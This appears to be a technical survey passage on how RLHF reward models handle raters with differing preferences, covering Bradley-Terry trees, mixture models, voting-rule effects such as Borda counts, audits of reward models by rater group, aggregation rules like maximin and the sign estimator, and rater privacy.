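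A forced choice can also hide that raters see no difference between the answers. Repeating a comparison can't distinguish people who waver between two real preferences from people who have none and pick at random, but a "no preference" button can. Saravanan and colleagues prove that researchers need both repeats and such a button to measure persistent disagreement and indifference separately. They tested this only on simulated data. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also relies on simulations, in which letting people report indecision made learning their preferences much faster.

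Measuring τ for a single pair of answers takes many repeats. In the example, 64 repeats would give a standard error of about 0.12, so most researchers would have to combine data from many questions.

### Looking for types without covariates

A mixture model searches for hidden types directly. It assumes that there are H types of rater, each with its own log-worths, and that a share ω_h of raters belongs to type h. Fang and colleagues give the probability for one comparison as

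P(i beats j) = ω₁σ(u_i⁽¹⁾ − u_j⁽¹⁾) + … + ω_Hσ(u_i⁽ᴴ⁾ − u_j⁽ᴴ⁾)

When raters make several comparisons, a latent-class model also assumes that each rater keeps the same type throughout. For each type, it multiplies the probabilities of all the rater's choices, then averages these products across types, weighted by each type's share.

Analysts usually fit such models with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which starts from a guess, then alternates between estimating how likely each rater is to belong to each type and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each type with the raters weighted by those probabilities. If a rater chooses the direct answer in three of four comparisons, the odds are 16 to 1, with the two types from the example, that this rater likes direct answers. The rater's comparisons therefore count 94% towards that type's log-worths and 6% towards the other's. After a single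 comparison, the figures would be 80% and 20%.

The function `btmix` in the R package *psychomix* (Frick, Leisch and colleagues, 2026) fits these models by EM (R Documentation, *Finite Mixtures of Bradley-Terry Models*). The package can also use covariates to predict which type a rater belongs to, so an analyst could check whether age is related to the hidden types even if it doesn't separate them cleanly.

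Fitting a mixture model with EM can produce a poor solution, so it needs several starting points, and the analyst has to choose the number of types. If tastes vary continuously, the model will still divide raters into types, much as a tree approximates a gradual change with steps. A mixture also needs to see some of a new rater's choices before it can place them, while a tree needs only their covariates.

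Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted a mixture of several sets of preferences to human choices from the Moral Machine, a project in which people decide whom a runaway car should sacrifice. The mixture weights were as spread out as they would be with about 2.6 equally common sets. However, the model draws a set afresh for every comparison, so it can't show whether different people hold different sets or the same people switch between them.

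### How much each rater has to tell us

A mixture model can find hidden types of rater only if different mixtures would produce different data. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue that choices between two answers aren't enough for this, but choices among three are. They model a rater's reward as βᵀψ, where ψ lists the answer's features and the weights β vary between raters. If half of the raters have weights β and the other half have −β, every pair of answers splits 50–50, because the logistic function satisfies σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1. So if each rater makes only one choice between two answers, the data can't reveal β, even with infinitely many raters.

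The problem also occurs when the split is uneven. If 60% of raters have weights β and 40% have −β, the percentage choosing each answer is the same as if 20% had weights β and 80% chose by coin toss. In the earlier example, either population would choose the direct answer 56% of the time.

Chidambaram and colleagues then use a 2012 theorem from econometrics by Fox and others. It shows that one choice from each of infinitely many raters determines the whole distribution of β if the reward is linear, the choices follow the logit formula (the Plackett-Luce formula for a first choice), and four conditions hold:

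- Each rater chooses from at least three answers.
- The answers' features vary over an open set that includes zero, so that they can change slightly in any direction.
- A rater's weights are independent of the features of the answers they see.
- Very large weights are rare enough. Formally, if m_l is the average of ‖β‖ˡ, every m_l must be finite and the sum of m_l^(−1/l) over all l must be infinite. Normal and uniform distributions satisfy this.

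RLHF data can easily break these conditions. Labels such as "refusal" are either present or absent, not continuous. People who write their own prompts, as in PRISM and HUMAINE, influence which answers they see, so their tastes may be related to the answers' features.

A third answer helps because the two types' opposite preferences no longer cancel. Suppose raters choose between one direct answer and two hedged ones. For raters who like direct answers, the worths are 4, 1 and 1, and the direct answer wins 67% of the time. For raters who like hedged answers, the worths are ¼, 1 and 1, and it wins 11% of the time. If the two types are equally common, the direct answer wins 39% of the time overall. Raters choosing at random would pick it 33% of the time, so it gains more from the first type than it loses from the second. With two direct answers and one hedged one, the hedged answer would also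 win 39% of the time. A single scale can't fit both results, because it would have to rank direct answers above hedged ones in the first case and below them in the second.

This evidence depends heavily on the choice formula. If the two hedged answers are nearly identical, raters with no preference might first choose between direct and hedged, and pick one of the hedged answers at random only if they chose hedged. The direct answer would then win 50% of the time even without hidden types. Fang and colleagues note that critics often object to the formula for this reason. Three-way choices are also less efficient than repeats in this example, since detecting the difference between 39% and 33% would take about 580 raters.

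Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on three simulated personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated user made one choice, and the researchers trained a set of language models to fit the hidden types. When users chose between two answers, the best model for each of the opposite personalities predicted 52% and 55% of that personality's choices. When users chose among three, both figures rose to 58%. Models trained with the true labels reached 76% and 77%, so three-way choices made up only a small part of the difference. A choice among three answers also contains more information than a choice between two, which could explain some of the gain.

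Their abstract says that pairs are insufficient for any finite amount of data per user, but their proof covers only one pair per user. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) shows that two pairs per user are enough. One comparison per person determines the average of people's weights but not their spread, while two determine the entire distribution. This result assumes that rewards are linear and that researchers can create answers that differ in any combination of features. The main proof also assumes that people always choose the better answer, but the paper extends the result to Bradley-Terry choices.

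Even one pair per rater can be enough if there are exactly two types. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove that the win shares for all pairs of at least five items almost always determine both sets of log-worths and the size of each type. Four items are too few because they leave seven unknowns (six free log-worths and one type's share) but only six pairs. Five items give nine unknowns and ten pairs. The exceptions have probability zero if the log-worths are drawn at random, but they include two types with exactly opposite preferences. The proof also assumes exact win shares, so nearly opposite types would be hard to recover from a real sample.

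The most important requirement for RLHF data is therefore a rater ID. Without one, an analyst can't tell which comparisons came from the same person and has to rely on much stronger assumptions.

### Three groups that no single scale can describe

Two opposite types of rater make a leaf's raters look indifferent overall, but a Bradley-Terry model still reproduces the leaf's percentages exactly. With three types, hidden disagreement can produce percentages that no Bradley-Terry model can match. Suppose a leaf contains three groups of equal size, and each group assigns the log-worths 2, 0 and −2 in a different order.

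| | A | B | C | A beats B | B beats C | C beats A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 88% | 88% | 2% |
| Group 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 2% | 88% | 88% |
| Group 3 | 0 | −2 | 2 | 88% | 2% | 88% |
| All raters | | | | 59% | 59% | 59% |

Every group ranks A, B and C consistently, but the raters as a whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox for elections in the eighteenth century. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an RLHF example in which three people each have consistent preferences, but their two-thirds majorities form a cycle.

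If raters judge all three pairs equally often, each answer wins as often as it loses, so the pooled model gives all three the same score. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) explains that, in general, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones in Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. More common pairs count more in this measure, so the estimates can depend on which pairs raters see.

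A tree can fix this if a covariate distinguishes the groups. For example, if each group lives in a different country and ten raters from each country judge every pair once, the expected test statistic would be about 46, far above the threshold of 9.5. The tree would separate the groups and recover all three orders, and the average reward-model loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.27.

Even a covariate that identifies only the first group would break the cycle. The other two groups together prefer C to B 55% of the time, B to A 55% of the time, and C to A 88% of the time, which gives a consistent order of C, B, A. But if every category of every covariate contains the three groups in equal shares, splitting doesn't help, because each branch contains the same cycle.

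### Cycles within one person

One person can also have cyclic preferences. A rater might prefer response A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its brevity, and C to A for its friendliness, if a different quality stands out in each pair. Dividing the raters cannot remove such a cycle, so the Bradley-Terry model will be wrong in every leaf.

The pooled percentages don't show whether a cycle comes from differences between groups or from individual raters. For each of the four kinds of raters below, the three log-worths are equal and the tree has no splits. In the second row, half of the raters choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, and the other half have the opposite preferences.

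| Raters | A beats B, B beats C, C beats A | Same choice when a pair is repeated | One rater's three choices form a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone tosses coins | 50% each | 50% | 25% |
| Two opposite types | 50% each | 75% | 8% |
| Three groups with rotated orders | 59% each | 85% | 3% |
| Everyone has the same cycle | 59% each | 52% | 28% |

Researchers can distinguish the last two cases by repeating pairs or by having the same raters judge all three pairs. If differences between groups cause the cycle, raters usually repeat their choices, and hardly any rater's own choices form a cycle. The table assumes that each rater's choices are independent apart from their stable preferences, so researchers should space out the comparisons.

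Language models, which developers also use as raters, provide evidence of cycles within a single chooser. Chawla and colleagues had seven language models repeatedly compare jokes, city populations, atomic half-lives and people in moral dilemmas. They tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the larger of those two percentages. Any statistical model with one score per item and independent, identically distributed random errors has this property. In nearly all cases, the violations were too large for such a model to explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and the order of the options fixed.

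For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model switches between several consistent orders, and a person could do the same. Someone who picks one of the three rotated orders at random for each comparison would produce exactly the last row of the table.

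### Testing whether a Bradley-Terry model fits

An analyst can also test directly whether the comparisons in a leaf fit any Bradley-Terry model. Under such a model with three items, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. In the cyclic example each is about 0.38, so they add up to 1.13. With 200 comparisons per pair, the test statistic would be about 21, above the 5% threshold of 3.84.

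The number of such checks grows quickly. A table of k items has k(k−1)/2 win shares but only k − 1 free log-worths, which leaves 351 checks for 28 models. Traditional chi-squared tests are unreliable when each pair has only a few comparisons. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, developed a test for this situation. When raters compare every pair k times, the smallest departure that it can reliably detect is proportional to

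1/√(nk)

where n is the number of items. Quadrupling either the number of comparisons per pair or the number of items halves this limit. They also prove that no test can improve on it by more than a constant factor. In practice, they set the threshold for rejecting the model with a permutation test, which uses rearranged versions of the data.

The test requires a well-connected network of comparisons that doesn't depend on the results. HUMAINE's method of choosing pairs violates this condition, so it could partly explain any rejection on HUMAINE data.

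The Bradley-Terry model can fit well even when raters disagree. It fits the pooled choices of the two opposite types exactly, because equal log-worths reproduce every 50% share. How a developer constructs the data can also guarantee a good fit. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model fits exactly if, for each prompt, the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, such as a generator of good answers and a generator of bad ones.

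### Models that allow cycles

If the test rejects the model, the analyst can give up the requirement that each answer has one score. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which assigns a score to each pair of answers. Its only restriction is that swapping the answers reverses the sign:

P(A beats B) = σ(s(A, B)), where s(B, A) = −s(A, B)

One simple way to get such scores is to place the answers on a circle and let s depend on the angle between them. If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart and s is 0.44 times the sine of the angle, each answer beats the next one 59% of the time. There is then no highest score to train towards. Some researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, here a mix of answers that no other answer beats on average.

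Dropping the single scale can also help a tree find differences that recorded covariates do explain. Suppose younger raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A 59% of the time each, and older raters have the opposite preferences. In both groups, each answer wins half of its comparisons. A Bradley-Terry tree tests only whether each answer's number of wins changes with age, so it wouldn't split, however many raters there were. A tree that estimated separate log-odds for each pair would find the difference easily. With three answers this adds one parameter to each leaf, but with 28 models each leaf would need 378 parameters instead of 27.

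### Reading a tree that does not split

If a tree has no splits, the tests found no significant change in the items' win counts along any recorded covariate. This means very little when there are few raters, but with many it rules out large average differences between the recorded groups. Raters within a group may still disagree strongly.

Repeated choices can make the result more informative because τ limits how much any characteristic could explain. If two equally large groups differ by d in how often they choose A, τ must be at least d². If τ is 0.04, for example, no characteristic, recorded or unrecorded, could divide the raters into halves whose rates of choosing A differ by more than 20 percentage points. A very small τ would mean the raters had hardly any stable disagreement for the tree to miss, at least on that kind of comparison.

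Repeats are poor at ruling out small differences, however. Suppose half of the raters choose A 55% of the time and the other half choose it 45% of the time. If a yes-or-no covariate identifies the halves, a tree has an 80% chance of splitting with about 800 raters who make one comparison each. Without the covariate, the difference has to be detected from raters repeating their choices 50.5% of the time instead of 50%, which takes about 78,000 repeated pairs. Many similar comparisons from each rater work much better. If each rater made 67, the median number per rater in Community Alignment (counting comparisons of all kinds), about 50 raters would be enough.

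If τ is large in an unsplit tree, the raters differ in stable ways that the covariates don't capture. The analyst could then fit a mixture, see which comparisons separate its types, and ask new raters about characteristics that might explain the differences, such as expertise in the subject.

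## What a pooled reward model does with groups that disagree

When a tree or a mixture model has found groups of raters with different, stable preferences, the developer usually still trains one language model for everyone, using one reward fitted to all the comparisons. Fitting that reward combines the groups' preferences by a particular rule, even if nobody chose the rule or knows the groups exist.

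### A majority with mild preferences and a minority with strong ones

Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 2 units of utility, measured as log-worth, and the other 40% prefer B by 6 units. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group almost never does. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, A's share of the choices is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−6) = 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.002 = 52.9%

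With enough data, a reward model will score A higher by 0.12, the log-odds of that share. But the average difference in utility is

0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2

which favours B.

The two results differ because a rater can at most choose B every time, however strongly they prefer it. If the minority preferred B by only 2 units, A would win 57.6% of comparisons. At 6 units A wins 52.9%, and at 60 units it would still win 52.8%. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives a similar example in which 70% of users prefer one option by a single unit. That option wins at least 51% of comparisons however much the other 30% dislike it, so there is no limit to how much average utility can be lost by using the pooled model.

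In the first example, the pooled model ranks A first whenever the mild group supplies more than 57% of the comparisons, but average utility is higher for A only if that group makes up more than 75% of the raters. Because the 57% is a share of comparisons rather than raters, a group can also lose influence if its members make fewer comparisons.

### The Borda count

With two answers, the pooled model simply follows the majority of choices. For larger sets, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that it ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of beating the other answers:

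Borda(i) = average over all other answers j of P(i beats j)

The result follows from the score contributions that a tree uses. Maximum likelihood makes each answer's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair is compared equally often, an answer with a higher score has more expected wins, and therefore more actual wins.

The theorem's three main conditions are that data is unlimited, every pair is equally likely to appear, and the reward function can give any answer any score. Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that if raters always choose the answer with the higher utility, an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings. The pooled reward therefore depends mainly on how many alternatives an answer beats, not on how much raters prefer it to them.

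The Borda order matches the order of average utility if raters' deviations from the average are independent across answers and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for each answer. Groups with opposing tastes can easily break this condition. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay for college. A pooled reward would teach the chatbot to mention the grants less, even though the information matters far more to poorer students.

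The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Someone who likes direct answers best, hedged answers second and refusals least could choose refusals over hedged answers to lower the score of hedged answers, the main rival to direct answers.

### How the choice of pairs changes the result

In real data, some answers appear more often than others. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that the pooled model's ranking of answers can then depend on which alternatives the developer included. Its example has two equally large groups and three answers.

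| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first group | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second group | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If answer 3 makes up 2% of the sampled answers and the other two are equally common, the pooled model ranks answer 2 above answer 1. At 4%, it ranks answer 1 above answer 2. The raters' preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more data wouldn't fix the problem.

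In another of their examples, one group strongly prefers long summaries, a second strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary comes first in the pooled order although it has the lowest average utility, but it wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so its reward would be 0.013 higher than the others'. In the example with three answers, the Borda counts of answers 1 and 2 differ by at most about a tenth of a percentage point. These examples prove that the order can be wrong, but training a language model on such small differences would hardly change it.

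Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. The most common such method, direct preference optimization (DPO), has an implicit reward that follows the same Borda order. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says DPO has no "theory of whose preferences count".

### What later work adds

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility an alignment method can lose. They put all utilities between 0 and 1 and multiply the differences by a constant β to get log-odds. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average utility to the average utility the method achieves. In the example with the strong minority, β is 6. If raters get zero utility from the answer they like less, A has an average utility of 0.2 and B has 0.4, so choosing A loses half of the best possible average utility, a ratio of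 2.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

which is about 3 when β is 6. Nash learning, which looks for the Nash equilibrium mentioned earlier, achieves this limit. For large β, the worst case for a pooled reward is at least about twice as bad. It can grow exponentially with β when training has to keep the language model close to its original version, as it normally does. These are worst cases, however. With only answers A and B to choose from, Nash learning would also pick A.

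Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) defend ordinary RLHF in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*. They note that developers usually collect only one label per pair of answers. They prove that if every pair of answers to a prompt has exactly one label, and one answer wins all its comparisons, the reward model gives that answer the highest score. If the labels form a complete ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

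This is weaker than it sounds, because the "majority" for each pair is a single person. In the example, that person would choose A 53% of the time, so the reward would depend on who happened to label the pair. A reward model also has to generalise across similar prompts, which again averages the labels of different people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that this need to generalise and the sparse data make it hard to see which rule a real reward model follows.

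If several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, training follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. Xiao and colleagues recommend this because an answer that beats all the others always ranks first. But keeping only the majority's choice treats A's 53% as if everyone had chosen A, so the strong minority has even less influence.

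### Auditing a reward model leaf by leaf

A developer can use a tree to find groups whose preferences an existing reward model predicts poorly. This requires raters whose choices were not used to train the reward model or fit the tree. The developer assigns each of these raters to a leaf, then calculates how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the rater chose, for each leaf. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) uses the same measure for demographic groups and calls a reward model fair if the rates are about equal across groups.

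Equal agreement rates can be misleading, because a reward model can't agree very often with people who choose inconsistently. Suppose a reward model ranks direct answers first, hedged answers second and refusals last, and a tree has three leaves. The raters in these leaves have, in order, the first, last and second sets of worths from the table at the start, and they compare all three pairs of answer types equally often.

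| Leaf | Share of raters | Choices that match the reward model | Choices that match the leaf's own order | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same order as the reward model | 50% | 76% | 76% | 0 |
| Same order, more error | 30% | 64% | 64% | 0 |
| Hedged answers first | 20% | 65% | 76% | 11 points |

The reward model matches raters' choices almost equally often in the second and third leaves, but its ranking conflicts with the leaf's own ranking only in the third. The useful figure is therefore how much less often the reward model matches the raters' choices than the leaf's own ranking does. The analyst estimates the leaf's ranking from the raters whose data were used to grow the tree.

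The analyst next compares the two orders pair by pair. To get the reward model's order, the analyst averages its scores for direct, hedged and refusing answers to the same prompts. In the third leaf, raters choose the hedged answer over the direct one 67% of the time, a gap of 0.69 in log-worth, but the reward model scores the direct answer higher. The analyst could report that the model's order conflicts with the preferences of 20% of raters on this pair and matches them on the other two. About 70 held-out comparisons of the pair, each from a different rater, would usually be enough to confirm that raters in this leaf prefer the hedged answer.

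Overall accuracy can completely hide this kind of conflict. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different preferences and trained a single reward model on different mixtures of the two groups.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2:1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6:1 | 72% | 45% |
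| 10:1 | 72% | 42% |

When the majority outnumbers the minority 10:1, the reward model predicts the minority's preferences correctly less than half the time. But if the test data had the same 10:1 mixture, its overall accuracy would be 69%, as high as with groups of equal size.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) audits existing reward models using opinion surveys instead of raters' comparisons of answers. It had the models score the possible responses to survey questions, then compared the scores with how demographic groups had responded. Some models' scores matched people's opinions better overall than others', but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was similar across models. A group that one reward model represents badly may therefore be represented badly by others too. A tree could add groups that nobody defined in advance, and it would measure preferences between actual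 answers.

### Different rules for the same disagreement

After an audit finds a conflict, the developer can change which raters to include, how much weight to give them, or how many models to train. In the example where 60% of raters have mild preferences and 40% have strong ones, the main proposals produce different results.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled reward | A |
| Both groups weighted equally | B, since A's share falls to 44% |
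| Highest average utility | B |
| Best result for the worst-off group | A, B or a mixture, depending on each group's zero point |
| Sign estimator | A |
| A separate reward for each group | A for the first group, B for the second |

### Reweighting the raters

If a group is underrepresented among raters, the simplest remedy is to give its members more weight. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, borrow a method from citizens' assemblies, which select members by lottery with quotas. They used PRISM and set quotas to match American adults on ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to panels of 145 raters that meet the quotas, making the lowest of any rater's chances of selection as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

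They tried two versions. The hard panel trains on the comparisons of one panel drawn from the lottery. The soft panel keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by their chance of selection:

loss = (1/145) × [π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ]

where πᵢ is rater i's chance of selection and Lᵢ is the average loss on that rater's comparisons. The soft panel's loss equals the hard panel's loss averaged over all the panels that the lottery could draw.

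Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with DPO and tested them on 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans helped write. GPT-5.2 judged which answers followed the principles best. For the largest model, the soft panel beat ordinary training on all of PRISM 52.0% of the time, and the hard panel beat it 61.8%.

The demographic weights probably explain little of the hard panel's advantage, because the soft panel has the same weights on average and gained only two points. The hard panel had 5,737 comparisons instead of 57,750 but the same number of training steps, so its model saw each comparison about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues retrained that model with fewer steps, and the order of the models stayed the same. But they drew only one panel for their main experiments, so its advantage may be due to chance. Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were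 in PRISM's American sample. The soft panel's small gain could also come partly from giving every rater's comparisons the same total weight before applying the demographic weights, which the ordinary training didn't do.

Weighting also can't help a minority that already has its correct share. If 60% of the population mildly prefers A, a perfectly representative panel will still choose A.

### Helping the worst-off group

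Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a separate reward for each group and then one language model that does as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. This is the maximin rule:

choose the model that maximises [lowest average reward of any group − penalty for moving away from the original model]

At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and trains the language model to increase that group's reward. If the groups are unknown, it estimates them with a version of the EM algorithm that assigns each rater to a single group. The leaves of a Bradley-Terry tree could replace these groups.

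In one experiment, GPT-4 judged how often a trained model beat its original version according to each of two groups' preferences. The maximin model won 57.5% of the time for one group and 60.0% for the other. A model trained with a single reward won 56.0% and 52.0% when the reward was trained on equal groups, and 55.1% and 45.1% when it was trained on a 10:1 mixture. The equal-group result is the fairer comparison because the maximin model also seems to have been trained on equal groups. The test had only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of the difference between those two models.

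A small group also has too little data for a good reward model of its own. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) therefore learn a set of features from all groups' data and estimate only the features' weights separately for each group. This resembles the partial pooling in HUMAINE's hierarchical model. They tested the method on film reviews and school maths problems, with simulated groups that shared some preferences. The table shows how well the answers suited the minority, on a scale from 0 to 1.

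| Minority's share | Reviews: separate rewards | Reviews: shared features | Maths: separate rewards | Maths: shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Shared features helped most when the minority was small. On the maths problems, separate rewards did better once the minority reached 15%. Separate rewards scored higher with a 1% minority than with 5% or 10%, which suggests that the results vary a lot between training runs.

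A deeper problem with the maximin rule is that the developer has to compare the groups' utility levels to find the worst-off group, but comparisons determine each group's utilities only up to an additive constant. For the two groups in the example, ignoring the penalty for changing the model, the same data can therefore lead to different results. If the developer sets everyone's utility for A to zero, the rule always chooses A. If the developer sets everyone's utility for B to zero, it always chooses B. If each group's two utilities sum to zero, it chooses each answer half of the time.

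In the 2026 conference version, Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that the constants are unknown and rely on an assumption about the form of the reward to make groups comparable. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted average of the groups' rewards ranks answers the same way whichever constants one picks. They recommend weighting everyone equally, but also prove that the resulting ranking can't be determined from anonymous comparisons.

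### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues try to recover the order of average utility without knowing anything about the raters. They first show why ordinary training doesn't recover it. If the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, the pooled reward is proportional to a weighted average of the raters' own rewards, and each rater's weight depends on the variance of their choices, p(1 − p). This variance is largest for raters whose choices are split almost evenly and close to zero for those who nearly always choose the same side. In the comparison of A and B, it is 0.105 for the mild group and 0.0025 for the strong one.

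Their sign estimator changes only the loss function. Ordinary training tries to match the percentage of people who choose each answer, while the sign estimator tries to put as many choices as possible on the correct side:

loss = −(2Y − 1) × sign(r(A) − r(B))

where Y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise. The loss is −1 for a correct prediction and +1 for a wrong one. Because this function jumps, they replace it with a smooth curve that becomes steeper during training.

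The sign estimator recovers the right order if raters' utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then prefers the answer with the higher average utility. In the example with a mild majority and a strong minority, the utilities aren't symmetric, so the sign estimator chooses A, as ordinary training does. If the two groups were equally large, the utilities would be symmetric and both methods would correctly choose B. The sign estimator therefore doesn't protect a small group with unusually strong preferences.

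The sign estimator can still help when one reward function has to fit many pairs at once. Aouad and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini imitate 200 people, based on their answers to a long survey, and state how likely each was to prefer one response to another. They measured error as the angle between the estimated reward weights and the true average, where 0° is perfect and 90° means the two are unrelated. The sign estimator reduced the angle from 63° to 41°, and the share of pairs ranked differently from average utility from about 12% to 8%, even though the simulated raters didn't satisfy the symmetry condition exactly.

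The sign estimator also did better than Chakraborty and colleagues' method for finding groups, which needs to know which comparisons came from the same person. Their method improved on ordinary training with two groups but got worse with three or five. According to the summary of the 2026 conference version of *The Sign Estimator*, the estimator also predicted preferences more accurately on real feedback. This is encouraging, but such a test can't show that the estimator recovers the true average utility of real raters, because nobody knows what that is.

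*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) argues that the loss function acts as a voting rule. Developers usually choose the loss for technical reasons, but a different loss can change whose preferences win.

### One rule, separate models or a record of the conflict

Researchers disagree about how to handle groups with different preferences. Shirali and colleagues give two reasons to train one model for everyone. The developer may not know which group a user belongs to, and on some questions a shared standard of truth or safety may matter more than personal taste. But people who agree on using one model can still disagree about how to combine preferences. Average utility gives strong preferences their full weight, which would help the students who need Pell Grants. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

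Separate models avoid overruling a group on matters of taste, such as the length of a summary. They take more compute to train and more storage, and the gain may be small, as it was for the individual adjustments in PRISM-X. They also don't remove the aggregation problem. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) says that pluralistic methods change the electorate but don't by themselves fix the voting rule. A leaf with hidden types of rater still has one reward, which pools their preferences as before.

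A more cautious approach is to record the conflict and let people examine it before deciding anything. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a reward model that gives each answer a range of possible utilities instead of one score. They tested it on Anthropic's HH data, where some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. The answers explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. This drop revealed the conflict even though the model had no information about which instructions each rater had received.

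They suggest that developers look closely at the answers with the widest ranges. A developer can also train the language model to avoid answers that score badly at the low end of their range, which settles the conflict in favour of caution. In a test on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. A version that used the low end of the range preferred it 13% of the time and was only slightly less accurate about helpfulness.

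Statistics can show that groups differ, estimate their sizes and calculate what each rule would do, but it can't establish that a unit of utility means the same thing in two groups. The minority's gap of 6 might mean that they care three times as much as the majority, or that they care equally and choose three times as consistently. In the second case, their gap would be 2 on the majority's scale, and average utility would favour A by 0.4 instead of B by 1.2. Checking raters on pairs with an obvious better answer can show which group makes more mistakes, but no number of choices can show how much one person's satisfaction should count against another's. Someone also has to decide whose preferences matter, since raters, users and people affected by the answers may be different populations.

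### The privacy cost of recording rater characteristics

Auditing groups requires information that raters may not want to share. Sana and colleagues' seven characteristics include religion and ethnicity, which European data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Even if each characteristic had only four categories, they would form 16,384 combinations, far more than the 1,394 raters in the study, so many raters would probably be the only person with their combination. Even with names removed, someone who knew a few facts about such a rater could find their entry and read their conversations, including those on controversial subjects.

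Sana and colleagues acknowledge the risks of privacy violations and misuse, and recommend strong governance. They used anonymous rater IDs and compared the raters only with public population statistics. They also point out that demographic quotas are imperfect proxies for values, so a rater may give up privacy and the data may still miss what makes their views different.

Fitting a Bradley-Terry tree can expose less about raters than publishing the full table would. For a categorical covariate, the test needs only the number of raters in each category and the sum of their score contributions. A survey company could hold the raters' characteristics, receive each rater's contributions under an ID, and return only these totals. After a split, it would have to fit the new models itself or reveal which raters are in each branch. It could also refuse to report on very small leaves.

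A developer who trains a separate model for each group needs to know the characteristics of users as well as raters, and has to ask users for them or infer them from conversations. The sign estimator has the advantage of needing neither characteristics nor rater IDs. But a developer who collects nothing about raters can't check which groups' preferences the resulting model overrides.
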